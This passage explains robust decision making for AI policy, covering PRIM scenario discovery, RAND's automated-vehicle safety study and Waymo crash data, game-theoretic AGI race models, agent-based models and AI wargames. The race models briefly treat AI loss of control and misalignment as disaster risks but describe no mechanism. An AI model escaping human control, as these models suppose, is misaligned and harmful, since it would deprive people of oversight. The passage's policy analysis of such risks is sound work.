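The table of four futures shows that the developer's own tests fail when progress is fast and the hazard is severe. Scenario discovery is a statistical search for such patterns in sets too large to check by eye, such as 1,000 futures with a dozen uncertainties.

The analysts first have to define failure. They can use an absolute standard, such as a score below 50, or a relative one, such as regret above 20. The two can give different results. When progress is fast and the hazard severe, the pause scores 45 and fails the absolute standard, but it passes the relative one because no listed policy does better. An absolute standard suits a legal requirement, while regret suits a choice among options that may all be bad.

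Suppose the analysts run the independent test in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. They then apply the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that looks for a box containing as many failures and as few successes as possible. A box is a set of limits on some of the uncertainties, such as "progress faster than this, and tests weaker than that".

PRIM starts with a box around all 1,000 futures, in which 20 percent fail. It then tries cutting a thin layer, say a tenth of the futures in the box, off each end of each uncertainty's range. Cutting off the 100 futures with the slowest progress might remove only 2 failures, leaving 198 in 900, or 22 percent. Cutting off the 100 with the fastest progress might remove 40, leaving 160 in 900, or about 18 percent. The algorithm makes the cut that raises the failure rate most and repeats the process on the smaller box. The documentation of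 TMIP-EMAT, another software package that includes PRIM, describes the same loop, which ends when the box meets a stopping rule. A final stage, called pasting, adds thin layers back if that improves the box.

The algorithm is called "patient" because it removes only a thin slice of the data at each step, so an early mistake does less damage than it would if the algorithm split the data in half each time.

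After some fourteen cuts, the box might hold 220 futures: those in which AI systems double the length of their tasks in less than 6.4 months and the independent test misses more than 30 percent of dangerous abilities. Of these futures, 165 are failures. Analysts judge the box by two figures:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Here it is 165 / 200, or 82.5 percent.
- Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Here it is 165 / 220, or 75 percent.

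The other 35 failures are scattered among the 780 futures outside the box, where the policy fails in less than 5 percent of cases. The official now has a short description of when the independent test fails. Neither fast progress nor a weak test is enough on its own to defeat it. As with the counts of bad cases in the water study, the density is not a probability.

Analysts want high coverage, high density and a description that people can follow, but ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, note that improving one of these often worsens another. A wider box captures more failures but also more successes. Adding conditions to a box can raise its density but make it too complicated to remember. The paper cites a rule of thumb of presenting no more than three or four boxes, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

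EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* illustrates the tradeoff between coverage and density by repeating a published analysis of 882 futures from a biomass energy study, 89 of which were of interest. Every case in PRIM's tightest box was of interest, but the box needed six conditions and caught only half of the 89. A wider box with four conditions reached 75 percent coverage and 77 percent density.

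The tutorial then reruns PRIM on ten resampled versions of the data to see which conditions recur. Three of the four appear every time: the amount of biomass available, the response of demand to price, and the price of a substitute. The fourth appears in nine of the ten, but a statistical test gives it little support, so the tutorial drops it. This lowers density to 72 percent and raises coverage slightly, to 76 percent. A search for a second box among the 21 cases left over finds nothing good enough to keep. Roughly a quarter of the cases therefore have no simple explanation, and analysts should report this along with the box.

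For a release rule, coverage probably deserves more weight than density, because a failure outside the box catches officials unprepared, whereas a false alarm leads them to prepare unnecessarily. They should also consider how severe the failures are. PRIM usually sorts futures into failures and non-failures, so a narrow miss counts the same as a catastrophe. If there are few catastrophes, the box will mostly describe narrow misses. Analysts can avoid this by running the search again with only the catastrophes marked as failures.

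Another weakness of PRIM is that it always takes the best next cut. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* that such a search can stop at a local optimum and miss a better box elsewhere. They propose running PRIM on many randomly altered versions of the data and combining the results.

The other weakness is that each side of a box limits only one uncertainty. Suppose a release rule fails whenever testing takes longer than domestic developers' lead over foreign ones. A six-month test fails against a five-month lead and a three-month test fails against a two-month lead, so the border between success and failure runs diagonally. PRIM can only approximate a diagonal with steps. ter Horst and colleagues tested an alternative that cuts at an angle, using artificial shapes whose true borders they knew, and it did no better than PRIM and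 other established methods. Angled cuts also produce conditions that combine several quantities in a weighted sum, which is hard to explain to a minister. When somebody suspects a diagonal border, a simpler fix is to give the algorithm the difference between the testing time and the lead as an extra input.

According to ter Horst and colleagues, the most widely used implementation of PRIM is in the Exploratory Modelling and Analysis (EMA) Workbench, a Python package. The free package also samples the futures and runs the model.

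### Revising the policy and starting again

The analysts use the box to decide what to change in the policy. In the invented example, the independent-testing policy fails when progress is fast and the test misses a lot. The government cannot slow progress on its own, but it can pay for better tests, limit the first months of release to vetted users so that an ability the test missed does less damage, or build a later rule change into the policy. The analysts add the revised policy to the list, run it in all the futures, and recalculate every regret, because a new policy can raise the best score in a future and so increase the regret of the other policies there.

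Officials should check where a revision raises a policy's score and where it lowers it. The independent test's largest regret, 25, comes from the future with fast progress and a mild hazard, where the delay does the most harm. Suppose a shorter test raises the score there from 75 to 80 but misses slightly more hazards. The score with fast progress and a severe hazard then falls from 25 to 22, and the largest regret drops from 25 to 23. By the minimax regret criterion, this is an improvement, although the policy now does worse in the most dangerous future. People who care most about that future should set a minimum score for it before revisions begin, because it will be harder to agree on one once it affects a particular company's product.

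The repetition also lets the analysts test their conclusion. In the climate study, they based their recommendation on only a few of the model's 30 uncertain inputs. They then used an algorithm to search the others for a plausible future that would overturn it. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. An RDM study of AI release rules should do the same, since it would make a confident recommendation easier to trust.

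Robust decision making has no rule for when to stop improving a plan. In the Southern California water study described earlier, adding every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the bad cases, but the agency chose a less extensive plan because each improvement was harder to carry out than the last. The analysts had ranked the plans by difficulty because they lacked better cost data. They gave the agency a list of plans with the number of bad cases for each, and the agency decided how much extra difficulty a further reduction in bad cases was worth.

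### The missing model

RDM needs a model for the relations, and the procedure does not supply one. The EMA Workbench accepts almost any simulation and returns a box with its coverage and density whether the simulation is good or bad. This is the main obstacle to using RDM in AI governance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes that the suitability of RDM and similar techniques for the most advanced AI systems "remains largely untested and highly context-dependent".

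A model of AI release would need assumptions about how often tests miss dangerous abilities, how many people would misuse them, how well defences would hold, and how competitors would respond to a delay. The climate analysts could reject any future that did not match fifty years of economic data. But there is no AI catastrophe on record, so a model in which the next generation of systems is harmless and one in which it is disastrous could fit the past equally well.

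Supporters of exploratory modelling can answer that they use models for problems where nobody can validate any single model. This answer is sound but limited. Officials can learn something from an unproven model if a policy does badly under every assumption that the policy's own supporters consider reasonable. With the loss formula above, two officials can already see that they disagree about whether H is above or below 150, which is more useful than learning that they disagree about AI.

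But varying the inputs does not correct a mistake in the relations. The formula leaves out competitors. If a three-month delay at home leads foreign developers to cut their own testing, the independent test does some harm that the formula omits, whatever the values of H, m, d, b and t. Scenario discovery cannot identify that condition either, because its boxes can only contain uncertainties that are in the model.

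Analysts can reduce this danger by using several models with different structures, as the comparison of 100 climate-economy structures did. For release decisions, somebody would first have to write those models, including some in which a delay helps and some in which it hurts. Drescher's proposed open-source model would be a start on one of them.

The cost of building the model also often puts RDM out of reach, even in fields with good data, and its developers have called for a lighter version that assembles a model quickly from expert judgment and workshops with the people affected. For AI, such a model would use the same judgments whose reliability Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, but it would use them as ranges, and an official could see which ones change the decision. A regulator with a few months and a small staff could reasonably start with this lighter version, using perhaps half a dozen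 disputed quantities and two or three rival versions of how competitors respond. It could use the results to decide which tests to pay for next, well before relying on those results to approve a release.

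## RAND's study of when to allow automated vehicles on the road

Analysts did have a workable model for one AI question, which was how safe an automated car should be before ordinary people can buy one. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND addressed it in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a completed computer study that appears to be the fullest use of RDM on an AI policy so far. The subject suited the method because there is a long record of road deaths, including more than 37,000 on American roads in 2016.

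### The policies, the model and the futures

Kalra and Groves compared three policies. The most permissive allows the sale of automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other two wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer, which some people would consider nearly perfect.

The uncertainties are the inputs of a model that Kalra and Groves document in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). In simplified form, the deaths in any year are

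deaths = V × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

where V is the total distance driven, s is the share of it that automated cars drive, and h and a are the deaths per mile for human-driven and automated cars. The growth of travel, and any extra travel that automated cars encourage, determine V. The speed and extent of adoption determine s. Safer ordinary cars lower h. The rate a depends on how safe automated cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

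At 2016 death rates, automated cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers and drive 5 percent of all miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of all miles would prevent about 26,600. Almost all the benefit would come decades after the first automated cars are sold.

Kalra and Groves tested the policies in 500 futures, each with its own assumptions about automated and ordinary cars. They judged the policies by a single measure, total road deaths over the years. They say the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve.

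### What the study found

The permissive policy saved more lives than either stricter policy in every future over the long run, and in nearly all futures over the short run. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the futures most favourable to waiting, the death tolls were about the same.

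The permissive policy therefore had no long-run regret in any of the 500 futures, and it ranks first among the three under every common robustness rule. RDM usually involves trade-offs between policies that fail in different futures, so this case was unusually easy. Kalra and Groves then looked for conditions under which waiting would do little harm. They concluded that automated cars would have to improve rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

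RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the result with two of the many possible futures:

| | Sell when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

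In the scenario where sales start early, automated vehicles are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035, five years before the other policy allows any sales.

A rough calculation shows where the gap of 520,000 lives comes from. Suppose adoption rises in a straight line, annual deaths without automated cars stay constant, and the early cars improve steadily until 2035. The early policy then saves about 1.9 times as many lives as the late one, close to the ratio in RAND's example. Only about a seventh of those lives are saved before 2040. Most of the advantage comes later, because many more people already own automated cars by then.

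On the same assumptions, the late policy would catch up if nearly perfect cars went on sale by about 2026 instead of 2040, because RAND's example assumes that people adopt nearly perfect cars faster than less safe ones. The result therefore depends heavily on how long developers would need to reach that standard without selling cars to the public.

### Learning by driving

RAND expected automated vehicles to improve slowly without widespread sales. Driving software improves through exposure to different roads, weather and situations, and in 2017 developers had only small fleets with safety drivers. Widespread sales would produce more miles and faster improvement. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* makes the same assumption, and argues that simulators and test tracks help but are less effective than real roads.

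If developers can learn most of what they need from simulation and a few thousand supervised cars, a strict standard delays the technology much less, and fewer lives are lost by waiting. The result also depends on how safe the cars are when they are first allowed on the road. All three policies admit only cars that are already safer than the average driver, so even under the permissive one the public does not have to accept more danger per mile now in exchange for less later. Total deaths could still rise at first, but only if people who switch to a car that is 10 percent safer also drive at least 11 percent more.

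Joyce Pressley, an injury researcher at Columbia University, told NBC News in *There May Be One Million Reasons Self-Driving Cars Make Sense* that the projections of lives saved seemed high and that the country takes decades to replace its cars. RAND's example allows 40 years for automated cars to reach 80 percent of miles driven. Slower replacement would reduce the lives saved under all three policies, so her objection challenges the half-million figure more than the ranking of the policies.

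While Kalra worked on the study, her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles, and he had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the report. Gifts from RAND's supporters and its own income paid for the work. RAND had taken a similar position before it published the model, in its commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), which warned against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good.

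RAND published the model's documentation and a public tool, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), in which readers can enter their own assumptions and see how many deaths result. This is a better safeguard than the disclosure alone because outsiders can check the assumptions, whereas they cannot check a statement about influence. However, it only covers the factors that Kalra and Groves put in the model.

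### What robotaxis have shown since

The best evidence on the learning assumption now comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. Americans drive that far in a little over a minute. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, and the reduction was 82 percent according to its own figures.

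So Waymo had a large safety advantage long before its cars were in widespread use, which is close to the condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. The advantage then barely changed as mileage grew 38-fold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Waymo expanded to new cities and later adjusted its benchmark for the streets it uses most. The software may also have little left to learn. Most of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are of kinds that other drivers can cause. About half involve one vehicle hitting another from behind, and according to *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo cars rear-end others 91 percent less often than human drivers do but are rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

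Other evidence supports RAND. Google started its project in 2009, so the first 7.1 million driverless miles followed more than a decade of development. Waymo also runs taxis on selected city streets, whereas a car for private buyers would have to cope with freeways, rural roads and snow. The Waymo data weaken the claim that only mass use can make automated cars much safer than human drivers, but they provide much less evidence about how long it would take to develop a car that can drive anywhere.

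IIHS, which American car insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, and crashes with injuries were 81 percent lower. The overall reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

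These figures show that whether Waymo would meet a safety standard depends on which crashes a regulator counts. Waymo would pass the 75 percent standard on injury crashes but fail it on all crashes that people would report to the police. It would pass even the 90 percent standard on crashes that cause serious injury or death, which by its own count are 95 percent fewer than the benchmark. The study counted deaths, for which there is the least evidence. In September 2026, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* noted that Waymo had not yet driven enough to report fatal crashes separately.

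Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths a year is about 12 per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, too few for a meaningful comparison. If a car really were 10 percent safer, it would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total, before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded in an earlier RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, that proving reliability takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

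The policy that did best in all 500 futures is also the hardest to enforce, because small advantages are much harder to detect than large ones. Kalra acknowledged the problem in 2017, when there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had met a given standard. A regulator could measure injury crashes instead of deaths, assuming that both fall at a similar rate.

The data for that are still poor. IIHS staff had to read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles to judge which would normally have reached the police, and they concluded that only 22 percent would have. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares only the types of crash, not how often they happen.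 Waymo's data are limited too, because its cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study and often drove empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Kalra and Groves acknowledged that winning public support is more complicated than it appears from their numbers. A backlash after a crash could halt the industry, which Kalra said could lead to the greatest loss of life over time. She suggested that the right standard was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", which is more cautious than the position supported by the results from the 500 futures.

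RAND's paired example can show how much a backlash would matter. If selling slightly safer cars in 2020 provoked a backlash that ended the technology, and waiting until 2040 avoided it, the early policy would save nobody and the late one would save 580,000 people. The early policy would then have a regret of 580,000 lives. Without a backlash, the late policy has a regret of 520,000. Waiting therefore has the smaller maximum regret and becomes the minimax-regret choice once such a backlash is considered possible. An official who maximises the average number of lives saved would still allow early sales unless the chance of such a backlash were above about 47 percent.

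This is an extreme assumption. If a backlash only postponed sales until 2040, the early policy would do about as well as waiting. But adding one uncertainty can make a policy that performed best in every future reasonably disputable. Public anger at robotaxis can also arise without human deaths. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, protests followed incidents in which Waymo cars killed animals, and a San Francisco supervisor urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether automated cars may operate in their communities.

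The total also doesn't show how deaths are distributed among road users. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that society might reject a net gain in safety if, for example, fewer people in cars died but more cyclists did. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, likewise treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point. Waymo's figures show no such shift so far, with injury crashes 93 percent lower for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. But a regulator who cared about the distribution of deaths would need a separate count for each group, which RAND's model could produce only if somebody estimated how adoption affects each one.

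Other critics object to the list of policies. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promises of lives saved by self-driving cars have crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. All three of RAND's policies are rules for admitting automated cars. Speed limiters or devices that stop drunk people from starting a car might save many lives in the same futures, and the permissive policy could have large regret compared with them. But a government could adopt these measures and still admit automated cars. Zipper (2026), in a Bloomberg article, disputes the related claim that regulations slowing robotaxis in effect kill people.

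### How far the result applies to general-purpose AI

RAND's result depends on three features of automated cars that most general-purpose AI lacks. One is that the cars' main benefit and main harm can both be measured in road deaths, so analysts can subtract one from the other. A ministry deciding when to release a general-purpose model has no common unit for comparing faster medical research, easier cyberattacks and lost jobs.

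Automated vehicles also replace human driving, which has a known death toll. The harm from delaying them is measurable because human drivers will kill tens of thousands of people in the meantime. A general-purpose AI model does many things that nobody did before, so there is often no human accident rate to compare it with, and "10 percent safer than a person" has no clear meaning.

Finally, a flawed car harms people one crash at a time, so regulators can see the pattern and stop sales, and developers can correct the fault. Everyday misuse of AI, such as fraud or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, is somewhat similar, and companies do learn from it after release. But a model might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack without any smaller incidents beforehand, so releasing it early could bring the harm without the learning that justified early release in RAND's study.

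The closest match would be software for a single task in which human mistakes are already counted, such as reading X-rays for cancer. Analysts could compare early and late approval by the number of cancers missed, and vary how quickly the software improves with use. They would also have to include the possibility that doctors lose the skill to catch the software's mistakes, since leaving this out would favour early approval, just as RAND's omission of a backlash favoured early sales.

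## Models and games of competition between AI developers

RAND could compare policies in the same set of futures because a rule about automated cars does not make human drivers crash more often, and a groundwater plan does not change the rainfall. But governments and companies racing to build more capable AI watch one another, so one side's policy changes what the other does. A foreign developer might copy a new testing rule, ignore it, or test less to catch up. A rival who knows the trigger for a planned response can also stay just short of it.

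An analyst might test a cautious policy and a fast one against the same set of speeds for the rival, drawn at random from a range. This assumes that the rival moves at the same speed whichever policy the government picks. The analysis understates the benefit of caution if the rival would slow down when the government does, and overstates it if the rival would speed up. Researchers have tried to capture such reactions with algebra, simulated actors that follow rules, and people playing the rivals.

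### Two countries and one prize

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race to AGI as a game between two countries. The model is complete and worked out entirely in algebra.

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into limiting risk. Exactly one country wins by developing AGI and receives A, while the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

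Against a rival at the baseline pace, a country that also holds back expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The gain from accelerating is the difference:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first part is the temptation to race, which is the improvement in the country's odds of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whether or not it accelerates too, so only the temptation affects its choice. As long as winning is worth more than losing, the country does better to accelerate if its rival does.

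The cost c matters only when the rival holds back. If the temptation is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the temptation is smaller than c, each country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. The countries then face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

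In an invented example of the switch, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the temptation is 0.25 × 80, or 20 units.

| One country's expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Let c be the expected loss from the extra risk of disaster that a country creates by accelerating. When c is 10, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's payoff from 60 to 70, so each country has a reason to accelerate. When c is 30, accelerating lowers the payoff from 60 to 50. The switch happens at c = 20. If a disaster would reduce a country's payoff by 500 units, the countries stop being in a prisoner's dilemma once they believe that accelerating adds more than 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

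Policy can also reduce the temptation to accelerate. With c at 10, restraint would become stable if a promise to share the benefits of AGI raised the loser's payoff from 20 to more than 60. It would also become stable if acceleration were made less effective, so that it raised a country's chance of winning from 50 percent to less than 62.5 percent instead of to 75 percent.

Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, so the race can continue. Holding back is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will also hold back exceeds the temptation divided by c. Each country must therefore be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back when c is 30, but only 20 percent sure when c is 100. When c is 10, no amount of trust is enough. This need for trust is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways for the United States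 and China to verify each other's commitments.

These results depend on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the simplifications that future work could change. Suppose instead that the harm is 10 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. Accelerating still gives a higher payoff than holding back if the rival is cautious, 70 rather than 60. But if the rival accelerates, holding back yields 30 and accelerating yields 20. Each country now wants to be the only one that accelerates, a pattern that game theorists call chicken. Threatening to match the rival's acceleration is then less credible, because carrying out the threat would hurt the country that made it.

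### When the race lasts for years

Countries can change pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also model the race in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Let C be the return to each country when both hold back and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries fix their pace at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

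((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example where c is 10, the term in square brackets is 10. If p is 0.9, restraint must earn a country at least 1.1 units more per round than racing alone would. If p is 0.5, it must earn at least 10 units more, so restraint becomes harder as AGI looks closer. It is not obvious why holding back would earn more in the meantime, unless hasty products cause expensive accidents or scare customers away.

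Restraint is easier if countries can respond to each other. In one strategy that Abraham and colleagues examine, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. When interim returns are the same whatever the countries choose, their condition for restraint reduces to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A cheating country gets better odds only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats. Otherwise, it has started a race in which both countries eventually incur c. With a temptation of 20 and c at 10, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50 percent, even though the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma.

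A round here lasts as long as one country takes to notice that the other has sped up and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year. If countries detect cheating and respond within a year, p, the chance that AGI has not arrived by the next round, is 0.7 and restraint holds. If they take three years, p falls to about 0.34 and restraint fails. How often a treaty requires inspections could therefore matter as much as the limits it sets.

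### Cumulative risk and the option of not building

In Abraham and colleagues' game, countries can only choose how fast to develop AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models a United States and a China that can sabotage each other. In the first version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's dominant strategy. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

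Repetition makes things worse in Root's model but can sustain restraint in the other. One possible reason is that the threat of later punishment deters a country only if its victim will be able to carry it out. A country that gains a decisive weapon or strikes first may not face that punishment.

Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation can appear in the last version of Root's model, which includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Abraham and colleagues subtract c only once, when AGI arrives, but some dangers last much longer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a disaster would mean a loss of 100 units and that hastily built systems carry a 2 percent chance of one in each year of use. The expected loss over one year is about 2 units, far less than the temptation of 20 in the earlier example. Over twelve years, the chance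 of disaster reaches 21.5 percent, and the expected loss of 21.5 units exceeds the temptation. A government that looks one year ahead would therefore race, while one that looks twelve years ahead would prefer an agreement if it trusted the other side.

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses another structure, in which it is possible for nobody to build a superintelligent system. If neither side builds one, both get zero. If one side builds it, it loses control with probability q and everyone suffers a loss D. Otherwise it wins W and its rival loses the same amount. Against a rival who holds back, building yields (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if

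q < W / (W + D)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of losing control reaches 50 percent. The essay quotes Hunter Ash taking a similar position, that deterrence fails unless that chance is well above 50 percent. If losing control is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, a probability that the heads of some AI companies have publicly given. One reader objected that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, for example to a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing. Better estimates of the chance of losing control (q) would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how good winning is (W) and how bad disaster is (D).

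The chance of winning a two-sided race does not affect this threshold but is central to the RAND condition, because the two models start from different assumptions. The essay assumes that a lone builder is sure to finish first, while Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that someone always develops AGI and that accelerating only improves a country's odds of winning. A policy that makes acceleration less effective would therefore help in Abraham and colleagues' model but do nothing in the essay's. Verification helps in both, but only once the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

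### What an ensemble would add

These researchers vary payoffs to explore futures without forecasting any of them or claiming to know c. This is a simple form of exploratory modelling, but it falls well short of RDM. Abraham and colleagues do not sample an ensemble, calculate regret or search for the conditions under which a listed policy fails, and Root describes a sequence of separate games.

Their condition would be easy to run through an ensemble. Suppose the improvement in odds from accelerating ranges from 5 to 45 percentage points, A − B from 20 to 180, and c from 0 to 100, with all values in each range equally likely. The average temptation is then 0.25 × 100, or 25 units, and a quarter of the futures are prisoner's dilemmas. If the analyst lets c range up to 200 instead, the share falls to an eighth. An analyst who wants to show that agreement is hopeless or easy can therefore choose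 a range that produces the desired share.

Analysts would learn more by comparing a verification agreement, a promise to share benefits and an all-out national effort in every future, with the rival choosing its best reply each time. Scenario discovery would need the ratio of the temptation to c as an input, because the border between the two games is also diagonal.

### Simulated competitors

Abraham and colleagues review a model in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) varied the competing teams' research ability, their hostility to each other and the information they had, to see the effects on safety precautions and the chance of a disaster. They found that some interventions reduce that chance, but their model does not explain why teams invest in the race at all. The review also covers work on how competitors' rewards and punishments, the cost of computing power, and changes in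 what each side knows can promote cooperation. Studies of incentives like these usually examine what a country or company would do if it calculated correctly.

Max Reddel proposes an agent-based model because he worries that real actors do not calculate correctly. In such a model, each simulated government, company, civil society group or user follows its own rules, and the analyst watches what happens when they interact. Reddel argues that models assuming perfect foresight and balanced markets would leave out surprise and panic, which matter if AI advances very quickly.

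In Reddel's example about existential risk, the analyst would run cases from a rapid race without safeguards to international cooperation with strict rules. An evolutionary algorithm would then search for good policies. It starts with many combinations of measures, keeps those that no other combination beats on one goal without doing worse on another, and mixes and alters them to produce new candidates. The analyst would find the futures in which the system does badly, search for policies suited to them, and test the results in tens of thousands of other futures.

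That is close to the full RDM procedure, though Reddel has only sketched it. The difficulty is choosing rules for how a company responds when a regulator tightens a standard or a rival announces a breakthrough, since there is little evidence for most such rules. An analyst could treat each plausible set of rules as its own group of futures.

Simulations can still show the effects of things the simple games omit, such as mistakes. Suppose two countries both hold back, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has accelerated. The chance that neither makes this mistake in ten years is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If one mistake starts a permanent race, the countries will probably be racing within ten years even though both prefer restraint. A more forgiving rule would reduce this danger but give a country that really was cheating more time, and a simulation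 could show how much forgiveness works best at different error rates.

Export controls are also hard to represent in a game where the two countries are identical. Suppose controls leave one country ahead, with a 70 percent chance of winning if neither accelerates. Accelerating alone would raise the leader's chance to 85 percent, or the laggard's from 30 to 35 percent. With A − B at 80 and c at 10, the laggard's temptation is 4 units, which is less than c, so it would hold back if the leader did. The leader's temptation is 12 units, so it accelerates, and the laggard then has no reason to hold back. With these invented numbers, the controls remove only the weaker country's reason to start a race.

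The two RAND race models would not be a good basis for studying job losses either, because they are about national advantage and shared danger. Workers' wages would need a separate model.

### The Intelligence Rising game

Human players can surprise a modeller in ways that a rule cannot. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, divided into two governments and two technology companies.

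In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. Research moves along a tree of technologies towards a level comparable to AGI. A facilitator decides what happens, based on each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

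Races destabilised the simulated world, and cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of the game. In most sessions, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for the consequences.

That last pattern is weak evidence about the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulate or prepare early. The players decided how governments responded, and most government teams failed to act early enough. That failure is still informative, since at least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who were experts in the field or training to be.

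The evidence about the sessions is also indirect. It comes from the reflections of three facilitators who helped create the game, ran the sessions they discussed and co-wrote the paper. They had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A colleague who had not run any sessions collected their answers separately before the group discussed them, which reduces the facilitators' influence on one another but not the effect of their shared outlook. Many players came from communities already worried about AI risk, and all five conference sessions took place at effective altruism events. The analysis also leaves out sessions that used a newer "policy tree" of measures for governing advanced AI, which might have provided more evidence about particular policies.

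### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs shorter exercises. Ten to sixteen people, usually playing senior American officials advising the president, spend two hours on a crisis that unfolds in two turns. By October 2025, according to Girven, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, or about six per scenario, with more than 1,400 player-hours. By August 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* put the total in the hundreds.

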